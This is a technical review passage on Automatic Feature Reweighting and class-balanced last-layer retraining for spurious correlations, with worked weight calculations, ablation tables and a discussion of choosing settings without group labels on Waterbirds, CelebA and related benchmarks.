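3. Run the reweighting set through the base model once. For each example i, store the features and the probability p̂_i that the base model gives to the correct class.
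4. Give each example the weight

   μ_i = β_i · exp(−γ p̂_i) / Σ_j β_j · exp(−γ p̂_j)

   where β_i is one divided by the number of reweighting examples in the same class. The setting γ, which is zero or larger, controls how strongly poor predictions count.
5. Starting from the old last layer φ̂, find the last layer φ that minimizes

   Σ_i μ_i · (−log p_i(φ)) + λ · ‖φ − φ̂‖²

   where p_i(φ) is the probability that the model with last layer φ gives to the correct class.

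AFR therefore sets each example's weight using the frequency of its class and the quality of the base model's prediction, not the frequency of its group. Two waterbirds with the same p̂ get the same weight, regardless of their backgrounds or how rare their groups are.

The weights sum to one and stay fixed during the refit. Because p̂ lies between 0 and 1, an example can have at most e^γ times the weight of another in its class, which is about 55 times at γ = 4. Setting γ to zero leaves only class balancing.

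The last term of the objective penalizes moving the new last layer away from the old one. A very large λ returns the base model, and λ = 0 lets the new layer fit the weighted data freely. Qiu and colleagues include the penalty to keep the model from losing too much accuracy on majority examples as it gains accuracy on minority ones, and to reduce overfitting to a small reweighting set.

Such a penalty restricts low-variance features more than high-variance ones. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyze the ordinary version, which pulls the weights of a linear classifier towards zero. Where a feature varies a lot, a small weight is enough to change the scores, so the penalty stays low. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, it can produce the same typical change in the scores with a hundredth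 of the penalty. They argue that spurious features tend to lie in high-variance directions. The same algebra applies to a penalty on changes from the old layer, so AFR can turn down a high-variance background feature with little penalty, but turning up a low-variance bird feature incurs a larger one.

The code repository for *Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR)* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) gives the commands for both stages. On Waterbirds, the refit takes 500 steps of full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, and the code caps the length of each gradient at 1. The last layer can therefore move at most 500 × 0.01 × 1 = 5 from where it started, even with λ = 0. The paper and the repository differ on some details. For example, the paper lists a cosine learning rate schedule for the Waterbirds base model, while the repository's command uses a constant rate.

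### A worked example

A 20% split of Waterbirds holds about 700 landbirds on land, 37 landbirds on water, 11 waterbirds on land and 211 waterbirds on water. For illustration, suppose the base model gives every image in a group the same p̂, shown in the second column. The other columns show each group's share of the total loss weight, and the last of them gives the shares that Qiu and colleagues report from their experiment.

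| Group | Assumed p̂ | Equal weights | γ = 0 | γ = 4 | Reported at γ = 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.98 | 73.0% | 47.5% | 36% | 23% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.60 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 9% | 15% |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.40 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 19% | 31% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.98 | 22.0% | 47.5% | 36% | 31% |

At γ = 4, a waterbird on land has the weight (1/222) · exp(−1.6) = 0.00091 before normalization, and a landbird on land has (1/737) · exp(−3.92) = 0.000027. The waterbird's weight is about 34 times the landbird's. Class balancing contributes a factor of 3.3, and the poor prediction contributes a factor of 10.2.

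The shares also determine how useful the background is to the new last layer. With equal weights, the background matches the label in 95% of the weighted data. Class balancing alone doesn't change this, because it scales both groups of a class by the same factor. In the example at γ = 4, the match falls to 72%. With the reported shares it is 54%, so a layer that relied on the background would do little better than chance.

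The slightly higher γ explains only a small part of the gap between the example and the reported shares. Using 4.4 in the example raises the share of waterbirds on land from 19% to 23%, but the reported share is 31%. The rest of the gap must come from the actual predictions, which are unlikely to be uniform within a group. A network trained to convergence is usually confident, so many of its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose 7 of the 11 waterbirds on land had a p̂ of 0.05 and the other 4 had 0.98. The average would still be about 0.4, but at γ = 4 the group's share would be 38%, and the 7 misclassified images would account for almost all of it. So a group can have a balanced share even when that share depends on only some of its images.

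### Effective sample size

Uneven weights make a fit noisier because fewer examples determine the result. The effective sample size measures this:

N_eff = 1 / Σ_i μ_i²

The effective sample size equals the number of examples when all weights are equal, and 1 when one example has all the weight. In the worked example, which has 959 images, it is 682 at γ = 0 and 230 at γ = 4. The reported shares at γ = 4.4 imply an effective sample size of at most about 100, if the split held the expected number of images from each group.

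Qiu and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 30 on Waterbirds, with the penalty removed. The effective sample size fell steeply until γ reached about 6 and then nearly levelled off. Worst-group accuracy was close to its best at γ = 6. At higher values it declined slightly and varied more between runs, but it stayed well above ERM's.

It levels off because raising γ has little further effect once the well-predicted examples have negligible weight. The remaining examples all have a p̂ near zero, so their weights hardly differ. At γ = 30, an example with a p̂ of 0.001 has only 1.3 times the weight of one with 0.01. The worst-predicted examples may include mislabeled or unusually hard ones, and a large γ makes the fit depend on those too.

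The useful range of γ depends on the dataset. For MultiNLI, the search ran from 100 to 100,000. At γ = 100, a sentence pair with a p̂ of 0.05 already has less than 1% of the weight of one in the same class with a p̂ of 0, so the refit depends almost entirely on pairs that the base model gets confidently wrong. (How to choose γ without group labels is a separate problem.)

### Removing or changing parts of the method

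AFR as published keeps the last layer from the step with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Qiu and colleagues tested how much this early stopping and the penalty contribute, retuning the remaining settings each time. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations over three runs.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% |
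| AFR | 90.4 ± 1.1% | 82.0 ± 0.5% | 73.4 ± 0.6% |
| AFR without the penalty | 90.1 ± 0.7% | 81.3 ± 1.8% | 71.1 ± 1.4% |
| AFR without early stopping | 89.9 ± 0.7% | 80.0 ± 1.6% | 71.1 ± 1.4% |

On the two image datasets, neither part matters much. On MultiNLI, dropping either one removes 2.3 of the 5.5 points that AFR gains over ERM, although differences of that size are uncertain with three runs.

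Even without early stopping, the number of steps and the cap on the gradient restrict how far the layer can move, so AFR doesn't train to the limit, where loss weights can lose their effect. Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining was still far from the maximum-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps. The ablation shows that AFR doesn't need a carefully chosen stopping point within its normal run, but not whether this holds for much longer runs.

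The size of the split had little effect. On Waterbirds, holding out 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training data gave 89.0%, 90.4%, 89.8% and 88.8%. On CelebA, the same splits gave 82.7%, 82.0%, 84.2% and 80.9%, so the default of 20% wasn't the best choice there. A larger reweighting set helps the refit but leaves less data for the extractor, and over this range the two effects roughly cancel.

The researchers also replaced exp(−γp̂) with two other functions and tuned γ for each. On Waterbirds, (1 − p̂)^γ gave 89.3% and p̂^(−γ) gave 89.1%, both within the noise of the original result. The exponential is less sensitive than p̂^(−γ) to a few extreme errors, which may be mislabeled images. At γ = 4, the exponential gives examples with p̂ of 0.001 and 0.01 almost equal weights, while p̂^(−γ) with γ = 1 gives the first ten times the weight of the second. Waterbirds without added label noise is a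 weak test of this difference.

The factor (1 − p)^γ comes from focal loss, an older method that *AIA²* (2026) uses as a baseline. Focal loss recomputes the factor throughout training from the current model's probability. With γ = 2, an example's factor falls from 0.36 to 0.01 as its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9, so it ends up with almost no influence. AFR instead computes its weights once, from the base model, so a waterbird on land keeps its weight even after the new layer has learned to classify it.

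Qiu and colleagues also tried AFR on data with no known spurious feature, where it should at least do no harm. On CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy fell from 89.6% to 89.3%. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals, average accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.1% on one test set and fell from 90.1% to 88.9% on the other.

### Running cost

On average across the benchmarks, AFR took about 6% longer than ERM, including the time to compute the features. Just Train Twice took 205% longer and Correct-n-Contrast 550% longer.

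Just Train Twice uses more compute than two ordinary training runs because heavy regularization makes its first model converge slowly and the copied examples make its second training set larger. Correct-n-Contrast uses even more because its contrastive loss requires a lot of computation.

The 550% overhead for Correct-n-Contrast is the least certain figure. Qiu and colleagues timed AFR and Just Train Twice on the same GPU but took the Correct-n-Contrast times from that method's paper. They also cite its developers as reporting that it takes ten times as long to train as ERM, but a 550% overhead would make it 6.5 times as long.

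AFR saves even more time when a practitioner has to try many settings, because they can all use the same base model. The Waterbirds search covered 33 values of γ and 5 of λ, or 165 combinations. With stored features, a refit often takes less than a minute, and at that rate the whole search would take under three hours. Just Train Twice has to train a full network for each combination it tries.

### Eleven images in the smallest group

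AFR can't upweight minority examples that aren't in the reweighting set. Qiu and colleagues consider this risk very small. They take a training set of 10,000 examples with a minority group of 5%, which leaves about 100 minority examples in a 20% split, and they put the chance of getting fewer than 10 at below 0.2%. (They give a standard deviation of about 30. It should be about 9, which makes their case stronger.)

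The Waterbirds dataset is much less favorable. A 20% split contains an average of 11 waterbirds on land, with a standard deviation of 3. The chance of getting none is about 4 in a million, but 29% of splits have fewer than 10, and about 10% have 7 or fewer.

AFR doesn't correct for an unlucky split, because it has no access to group frequencies. In the worked example at γ = 4, waterbirds on land would get 12% of the weight if the split had 6 of them and 25% if it had 16. At the reported share of 31%, each of the 11 waterbirds on land carries 2.8% of the total weight, as much as 86 landbirds on land. So if a few of them are gulls photographed in the same pose, the new layer may learn that pose.

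The published results suggest that the method works on Waterbirds despite this. The standard deviation over three runs was 1.1 points with a 20% split and 2.7 points with a 10% split, which leaves only 5 or 6 waterbirds on land. But the 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set also guided the choice of γ, λ and the stopping point for those runs.

That help is often unavailable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several correction methods, including DFR but not AFR, on small datasets whose validation data had the same strong correlation as the training data. It found that the shortage of minority examples made the choice of settings unreliable. If the Waterbirds validation set had the same group proportions as the training set, it would contain about 14 waterbirds on land. The refit and the choice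 of settings would then each depend on about a dozen such images.

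## Whether AFR balances the groups, and whether balance explains the gain

On Waterbirds, AFR's weights give the four groups fairly close to equal influence. On CelebA, no value of γ achieves this, yet worst-group accuracy still rises from 47.2% to 82.0%. AFR can therefore improve worst-group accuracy substantially without balancing the groups, and the source of its gain remains unclear.

### Blond women on CelebA

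The CelebA training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men, a ratio of 16.5 to 1. (Qiu and colleagues give 14, apparently from the rounded shares of 14% and 1%.) For the two groups to have equal total weight, the average blond man needs 16.5 times the weight of the average blond woman.

AFR can balance groups of very different sizes. Waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by 18.9 to 1, but at γ = 4.4 each group has 31% of the weight. The base model predicts most waterbirds on water well, so the factor exp(−γp̂) removes most of their weight. On CelebA, however, the base model does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, so a higher γ raises the weight of both groups.

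Suppose every p̂ is close to 0 or 1, so that at a large γ only misclassified images have noticeable weight. The ERM model misclassifies 52.8% of blond men, and there are 16.5 times as many blond women. The women's total weight would then be no more than the men's only if the model misclassified at most roughly 52.8 / 16.5 = 3.2% of the women. If it misclassified 10%, they would have about three times the men's weight.

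Qiu and colleagues' training curves show the resulting trade-off. At γ = 0, blond men have only about 3% of the weight, too little for the new layer to learn to classify them well. At γ = 4, accuracy improves for both blond groups but falls for people who aren't blond, especially women. This may be partly because AFR normalizes its weights over all examples together, so weighting by errors partly undoes the class balancing. When the blond class has too much weight, the model classifies too many people as blond. Even in the Waterbirds example, the classes are unbalanced, with 62% of the weight on waterbirds and 38% on landbirds.

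With 100 training steps and no penalty, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 75.9% at γ = 1, 81.1% at γ = 2, 72.1% at γ = 4 and 61.0% at γ = 8.

### A limit on weights based on predictions

A different formula might do better than AFR's. To find out, Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose the weights. For each example, the network took the base model's predicted probabilities and the true class label, and it produced a positive weight. The researchers used the group labels to train it, minimizing

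(1/4) Σ_g | W_g − 1/4 |

where W_g is the total weight of group g. A loss of zero would mean perfect balance. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units, which makes it far more flexible than a formula with a single setting γ. The group weights on CelebA still did not converge to 1/4.

This is because, with two classes, the inputs amount to p̂ and the class label, so two blond people with the same p̂ get the same weight whatever their gender. A smooth function can balance blond men and blond women only if men are at least as numerous as women in some range of p̂. Otherwise, women get most of the weight under any such function.

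Qiu and colleagues conclude that no function of the predictions and the class label can balance the groups on CelebA. Taken literally, this is too strong, because two images rarely have exactly the same p̂, and a sufficiently irregular function could therefore single out individual blond men. But finding that function would require group labels, which AFR is supposed to do without.

The weights that the network learned also resembled AFR's. Their logarithm fell roughly linearly as p̂ rose, with a different slope for each CelebA class. A separate γ for each class might therefore improve the balance a little, but this would add another setting to tune.

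The same limit applies to Just Train Twice, which reached 81.1% on CelebA, about the same as AFR. It doesn't apply to Correct-n-Contrast, which reached 88.8%, because that method changes the features instead of weighting examples.

To measure how much the imbalance lowers worst-group accuracy, Qiu and colleagues retrained the last layer on the same reweighting set with weights inversely proportional to the true group sizes. This raised worst-group accuracy to 86%. AFR reaches 82.0%, about nine tenths of that improvement over ERM, so most of the available gain on CelebA doesn't require equal groups.

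### Class-balanced last-layer retraining

Some of the gain comes from balancing the classes. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, tested this without weighting by errors. They held out a small part of the training data, trained on the rest, and refitted the last layer on the held-out part with equal numbers from each class in expectation. This beat class-balanced ERM on the full training set by up to 17 percentage points. They called the result "surprising and unexplained" because both parts of the data had the same group imbalance.

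In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, the same three researchers named the method class-balanced last-layer retraining and described its gain as a "free lunch". The method needs no group labels, even for choosing settings, because they fixed all settings in advance. The table shows worst-group accuracy when 5% of the training set is held out.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
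|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.4% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 67.4% |
| Class-balanced ERM | 72.6% | 66.3% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Class-balanced ERM on 95%, last layer refitted on 5% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 80.7% | 64.4% |

The researchers write that the method substantially improves results on three of the datasets, but these figures show a gain on only two. On Waterbirds, a 5% split leaves about three images of waterbirds on land for the refit. Choosing the best of four split sizes raised the Waterbirds result to 77.4%.

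Class balancing is essential to the gain. Balancing the classes when refitting the last layer on half of the validation set raised worst-group accuracy from 41.9% to 73.7% on CelebA and from 57.6% to 80.4% on CivilComments. On MultiNLI, where the classes are already equal in size, it made almost no difference (64.6% and 64.7%).

On CelebA, class weights make the model more likely to predict "blond" but leave the link between gender and hair color intact, as they do the link between background and bird type on Waterbirds. Giving blond people 5.7 times the weight balances the classes and, if the model's probabilities are accurate, multiplies the predicted odds of "blond" by about 5.7. For a blond man, a predicted probability of 0.20 would rise to 0.59, so the model would classify him correctly. This helps when the worst group belongs to the rarer class, as it does on CelebA and CivilComments.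 On Waterbirds, both classes contain a poorly predicted minority group, so shifting predictions toward "waterbird" helps waterbirds on land but harms landbirds on water.

### A first explanation that failed

Hill and colleagues, a team that includes two of the three researchers, later looked for the cause of the unexplained gain. Their first hypothesis combined two ideas, starting with neural collapse, in which long training makes the features of all examples in a class shrink towards the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so a last layer trained on the collapsed features would learn a biased boundary. Features of held-out examples don't collapse this way. The second idea is that gradient descent on held-out features moves the last layer towards the maximum-margin classifier, which under some conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy.

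Their experiments did not support either part. To measure collapse, they compared the spread of features within classes with the spread between class averages:

NC₁ = (1/C) · tr(Σ_within · Σ_between†)

Here C is the number of classes, the two Σ are covariance matrices, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure is zero under complete collapse. After an initial drop, it stayed roughly constant on all four benchmarks, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

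This measurement may have missed some collapse. Hill and colleagues list 100,352 features for ResNet-50, or 2,048 × 7 × 7. That suggests they used the features at all 49 image positions, before the network averages them into the 2,048 numbers that its last layer receives. The averaged features could collapse while the larger set still varied.

The evidence on margins is more direct. The refit approaches the maximum-margin classifier very slowly, so even if collapse does occur, the refit doesn't run long enough for the proposed mechanism to take full effect. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

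### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues then tested a simpler explanation, that last-layer retraining helps because the held-out data are better balanced than the training data. They defined the group ratio as the size of the minority group divided by that of the majority group within a class. They removed examples to set this ratio to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the training set and the held-out set. They balanced the classes and kept the total amount of data in each stage constant, so class balance or data quantity could not explain the results. They also trained the ERM models on the held-out data to make the comparison fair.

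Last-layer retraining significantly outperformed ERM only when the held-out set had a higher group ratio than the training set, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. At any given ratio, retraining the last layer led to about the same worst-group accuracy as training a whole network on data with that ratio. The match was closest on CivilComments, where the correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.99. The correlation averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds, 0.80 on MultiNLI and 0.74 on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients was 0.35.

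These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on only five ratios and almost any explanation in which balance helps would predict that the two accuracies rise together. The controlled comparison is more convincing because changing only the held-out ratio could turn a gain into a loss. It gave the same pattern with a Swin Transformer on the two image datasets. More balance is not always better, however, since accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

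### The free gain revised

The result changes the interpretation of the "free lunch", whose baseline was class-balanced ERM with upsampling. That method can make worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments when a whole network trains for a long time. In the 2023 figures, class balancing lowered ERM's accuracy on CivilComments from 63.8% to 60.2%. According to Hill and colleagues, the refit had so much room to improve because it started from a damaged model.

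Their experiment with class balancing in both stages, in which refitting could repair a badly trained CelebA network, supports this. When neither stage used class balancing, refitting was no better than ERM on any of the four benchmarks, and sometimes worse. Three combinations of balancing methods beat every fully trained model by at least one standard deviation, but the experiment had 64 combinations across the four benchmarks, so a few such results could be due to chance.

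Balance still doesn't explain the whole gain, because the refit also needs data the network hasn't trained on. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, class-balanced refitting on the original training set raised accuracy only from 66.3% to 66.9% on CelebA and from 60.2% to 61.9% on CivilComments. Refitting on held-out data, with the best of four split sizes, gave 73.0% and 77.9%, although the group proportions were the same. A plausible reason is that the network already fits its training examples, so the loss that the class weights multiply is already small.

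### What this implies for AFR

Hill and colleagues extend their explanation to AFR, but they report no experiments with it. They argue from the weight formula, which gives more weight to poorly predicted examples and so makes the held-out set more balanced in effect. They also point out that AFR with γ = 0 is class-balanced last-layer retraining with loss weights. (One small difference remains, since AFR starts from the old last layer and penalizes movement away from it, while their method starts from a new one.)

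We can use published results to roughly divide AFR's gain between class balancing and weighting by errors. In the 5% experiment, class balancing and refitting together raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 30.0 points on CelebA, left it unchanged on Waterbirds, and lowered it by 3.0 points on MultiNLI. AFR raised it by 34.8 points on CelebA, 17.8 on Waterbirds and 5.5 on MultiNLI. Most of AFR's gain on CelebA therefore seems to come from class balancing. On MultiNLI, class balancing can contribute almost nothing, so the benefit must come from weighting by errors, with help from the penalty and early stopping.

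The evidence on Waterbirds is less clear. Qiu and colleagues report that class balancing alone (γ = 0) raised worst-group accuracy significantly above ERM's. But in their test with 100 steps and no penalty, γ = 1 gave 72.3%, no better than ERM, while γ = 4 gave 84.4%. The gain at γ = 0 may have depended on longer training and on using group labels to choose the stopping point. Either way, class balancing alone leaves the background as predictive as before, so the rest of the gain must come from giving more weight to the examples the first model gets wrong.

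The comparison mixes experiments with different splits and different tuning, so it can't show exactly how much of the gain comes from balance. Even a rough estimate isn't possible for CivilComments, because the two papers used versions of the dataset with different groups. AFR's search on that dataset also included γ = 0, so tuning could remove the weighting by errors.

### Selecting examples by disagreement

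Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), also from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, gives a more direct test of whether a larger minority share raises accuracy. SELF selects 20, 100 or 500 examples from the held-out data and briefly trains the existing last layer on them with balanced classes. One variant picks the examples with the highest loss, and another picks those on which the final model and an earlier, partly trained copy disagree most. The disagreement variant needs class labels only for the selected examples, because disagreement doesn't depend on the true class.

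A simple linear model shows why disagreement could reveal minority examples. Suppose both models compute a score of αc + βs, where c is the core feature and s the spurious one, and that α + β is the same for both. If β differs by Δ between the models, α differs by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the scores differ by

|Δ| · |c − s|

This difference is larger on minority examples, where c and s have opposite signs and their sizes add up, than on majority examples, where they have the same sign and partly cancel. With c = 2, for example, it is |Δ| when s = 1 and 3|Δ| when s = −1. This works whichever model relies more on the spurious feature. Methods based on early errors need the early model to be the more biased one, but on CivilComments the later model was more biased, with worst-group accuracy falling as training continued.

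The next table compares the worst group's share of the selected examples with the resulting worst-group accuracy. On CelebA the worst group is blond men, and on CivilComments it is toxic comments that mention an identity. For random selection, the table gives the expected share.

| Selection | CelebA: share | CelebA: accuracy | CivilComments: share | CivilComments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
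| Random | 1% | 80.2 ± 6.4% | 7% | 80.5 ± 1.6% |
| Highest loss, final model | 25% | 83.0 ± 6.1% | 51% | 62.7 ± 4.6% |
| Highest loss, early model | 7% | 80.4 ± 3.9% | 37% | 65.8 ± 7.6% |
| Disagreement when units are switched off at random | 13% | 85.7 ± 1.6% | 13% | 69.9 ± 5.2% |
| Disagreement between early and final model | 2% | 83.9 ± 0.9% | 24% | 79.1 ± 2.1% |

A larger share of the worst group did not reliably lead to higher accuracy. On CelebA, the share ranged from 1% to 25% with little effect. On CivilComments, random selection did best and the set with the most worst-group examples did worst. (The paper's analysis of these shares lists somewhat different accuracies, by up to 9 points, but random selection comes from the main results and still contradicts a simple link.)

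The choice of individual examples probably matters too. The highest-loss examples may be mislabeled or too hard to classify with the existing features. On CivilComments, the retrained layer classified only 0.4% of its own highest-loss examples correctly, compared with 58.1% of those chosen by disagreement between the early and final models. AFR keeps every example in the refit, so this problem arises mainly when γ is very large.

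Worst-group accuracy can also improve without any change in the example weights. Holstege and colleagues whitened fixed features, removing the correlations between them and giving every direction the same variance, and then fitted class-balanced linear classifiers. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Whitening removes the advantage that a penalty on large classifier coefficients gives to high-variance features such as the background. It also improved a modified version of AFR on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to that version on CelebA or MultiNLI.

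Group balance is the best-supported explanation for why last-layer retraining works, but an incomplete one. The retraining also depends on using unseen data, on which examples get the weight, and on the scale of the features.

### The features still encode the spurious attribute

AFR changes how much the last layer relies on each feature but leaves the features unchanged. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) tested how this affects a model when it is later retrained. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA with several methods, froze the features, and fitted a new last layer to the original imbalanced training data. In a separate test, they continued ordinary ERM training of the whole network for 30 epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

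| Method | As trained | New last layer, imbalanced data | After 30 more epochs of ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 40.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 81.1% | 36.5% | 42.8% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 42.6% |

Nearly all the improvement disappeared in both tests, even for Just Train Twice and group DRO, which train the whole network. When the researchers instead fitted the new layer to group-balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy was about 79% to 84%. The same features can therefore support either a robust classifier or a biased one. The two kinds of refit also used different optimizers, and only the balanced one used unseen images, so balance may not explain the whole difference.

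For each of the four methods in the table, a linear classifier trained on the features also predicted gender with 92% to 93% accuracy, while always answering "female" would score 61% on the test set. The features therefore contain information about gender, although the original last layer may not use it. Deng and colleagues did not test AFR, but its features come from ordinary ERM training, like those of DFR. If someone later fine-tunes an AFR model on more data with the same imbalance, its gain will probably disappear in the same way.

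Deng and colleagues changed the features by penalizing the distance between the average features of men and women within each hair-color class. With this penalty, a group DRO network reached 64.1% accuracy after the imbalanced refit, compared with 40.7% without the penalty, and the accuracy of predicting gender fell from 92.5% to 72.2%. The penalty helped less when the whole network was trained further, raising accuracy only from 42.6% to 44.4%. It also requires attribute labels for the training images, which are unavailable in the problem AFR addresses.

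## Choosing settings when no group labels exist

AFR's published results depend on group labels, because Qiu and colleagues used labeled validation data to choose its settings and stopping step. Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast rely on such data too. On Waterbirds, AFR's 165 combinations of settings with 500 steps each meant that group labels picked the reported last layer from about 82,500 candidates. (Most of these were nearly identical, since one step changes little.)

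Nobody can build such a validation set for an unknown spurious attribute, as *Just Train Twice* concedes.

### Tuning on average accuracy

Average validation accuracy is the obvious substitute, and it requires only class labels. *Just Train Twice* compares tuning by average validation accuracy with tuning by worst-group validation accuracy for three methods. One of these methods, CVaR DRO, minimizes the average loss over the worst-predicted fraction of the training examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

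| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) repeats the 40.6% as Just Train Twice's result without group labels. It lists an average accuracy of 88.0% beside it, but that figure is for the model tuned on worst-group accuracy.

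Just Train Twice's 40.6% on CelebA is below ERM's 47.2%, but this doesn't show that the method did harm, because the researchers tuned the ERM baseline on worst-group accuracy as well. Tuning on average accuracy can lead to a low upweighting factor, which removes most of the method's effect.

A practitioner who tuned AFR on average accuracy would reject the settings that help blond men most, because blond men make up only 0.85% of CelebA's training images. If the validation set has similar proportions, AFR's improvement in accuracy on blond men, from 47.2% to 82.0%, adds only 0.3 points to the average. A loss of 0.7 points among non-blond women cancels that gain. AFR's average accuracy on CelebA is 91.3%, compared with 95.6% for ERM.

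A few group labels are often enough to choose settings. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the validation set (about 120 images), but fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with a twentieth (993 images), no worse than with the full set. AFR also works with few labels.

However, the Waterbirds figure makes the approach look better than it should. The 120 images include about 13 waterbirds on land because the validation set has balanced backgrounds within each class. A random sample with the training proportions would need about 1,100 images to include as many. Datasets with more groups also require more labels, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

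### AFR with fixed settings

Qiu and colleagues ran AFR with 100 steps and no penalty, which shows how it performs without tuning. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of these runs and the share of tuned AFR's gain over ERM that each value of γ preserves.

| Setting | Waterbirds | Share of tuned gain | CelebA | Share of tuned gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 0% | 47.2% | 0% |
| γ = 1 | 72.3 ± 1.8% | −2% | 75.9 ± 1.7% | 82% |
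| γ = 2 | 76.2 ± 3.5% | 20% | 81.1 ± 1.4% | 97% |
| γ = 4 | 84.4 ± 3.3% | 66% | 72.1 ± 1.1% | 72% |
| γ = 8 | 84.1 ± 4.7% | 65% | 61.0 ± 0.9% | 40% |
| Tuned with group labels | 90.4 ± 1.1% | 100% | 82.0 ± 0.5% | 100% |

The γ that works best on CelebA loses four fifths of the gain on Waterbirds. A γ of 4 is a reasonable compromise that keeps about two thirds of the gain on each, but we know that only because both datasets have group labels. Nothing suggests that 4 would suit a third dataset.

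The search ranges reflect this difference, running from 4 to 20 on Waterbirds, from 1 to 3 on CelebA, and far higher on MultiNLI. A practitioner with an unfamiliar dataset has no comparable range to start from.

These results seem to conflict with the paper's claim that AFR is robust to γ. That claim is based on the Waterbirds runs with γ up to 30 and on similar CelebA runs in which accuracy was almost constant. But those runs kept the step with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. With a fixed number of steps, CelebA accuracy fell by 20 points between γ = 2 and γ = 8. Using group labels to choose when to stop can probably compensate for a poor γ by ending the run before the excess weight on blond people does much damage.

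Tuning γ and λ with group labels can also compensate for the lack of early stopping. With this tuning, AFR without early stopping lost at most 2.3 points on the three datasets tested. The losses become large only when neither the stopping point nor γ is chosen with group labels, as is the case when the spurious attribute is unknown.

Untuned AFR matched or beat ERM in seven of the eight cases and was 0.3 points behind in the other. It is a much better option than Just Train Twice when that method is tuned on average accuracy.

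### Worst-class accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose choosing models by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, which requires only class labels. They tested it as a rule for when to stop training, across many methods and twelve datasets. For each run, they measured how far the chosen model's worst-group accuracy on the test set fell below the best the run reached. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points.

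| Stopping rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CXRMultisite | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 | 10.2 |

Worst-class accuracy was clearly the better rule, and it beat nearly every other label-free criterion tested. It works when the worst group belongs to a class that the model predicts poorly as a whole. On CelebA, for instance, ERM does worse on blond people of both genders than on non-blond people, so a model that recognizes more blond people usually recognizes more blond men.

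Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy fails when accuracy is similar across classes but differs between groups within a class. On a validation set with the training proportions of Waterbirds, a model that uses only the background would classify 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds correctly. Its worst-class accuracy would be 95%, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. It would still be selected over a model with 92% accuracy on every group.

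This problem does not appear on the real Waterbirds validation set, because its backgrounds are balanced, so the background-only model scores 50% on both classes. Hill and colleagues note that Waterbirds is the only one of the four standard benchmarks whose held-out data are distributed differently from the training data. The small shortfall of 0.8 points is therefore weak evidence about results with an ordinary random sample.

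CXRMultisite is closer to that situation. It combines chest X-rays from two sources, with 90% of the pneumonia cases from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other, and Yang and colleagues split it at random. On this dataset, choosing settings by worst-class accuracy worked barely better than choosing them by overall accuracy.

When to stop training is only one of the settings to choose. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings per method and chose among them by worst-class accuracy. They report that the lack of validation group labels lowered performance by less than 2 points on average across all methods.

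The average hides large differences between datasets. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 71.2%, close to the 72.0% it reached when the researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy on the test set. On CivilComments it dropped from 64.3% to 51.0%, and on CelebA from 70.0% to 48.3%, below the 57.6% that ERM reached with settings also chosen without group labels. Selecting on the test set exaggerates the loss somewhat, and the 70.0% varied by 10 points between runs, but a method that weights errors heavily evidently depends more on group labels than the average suggests.

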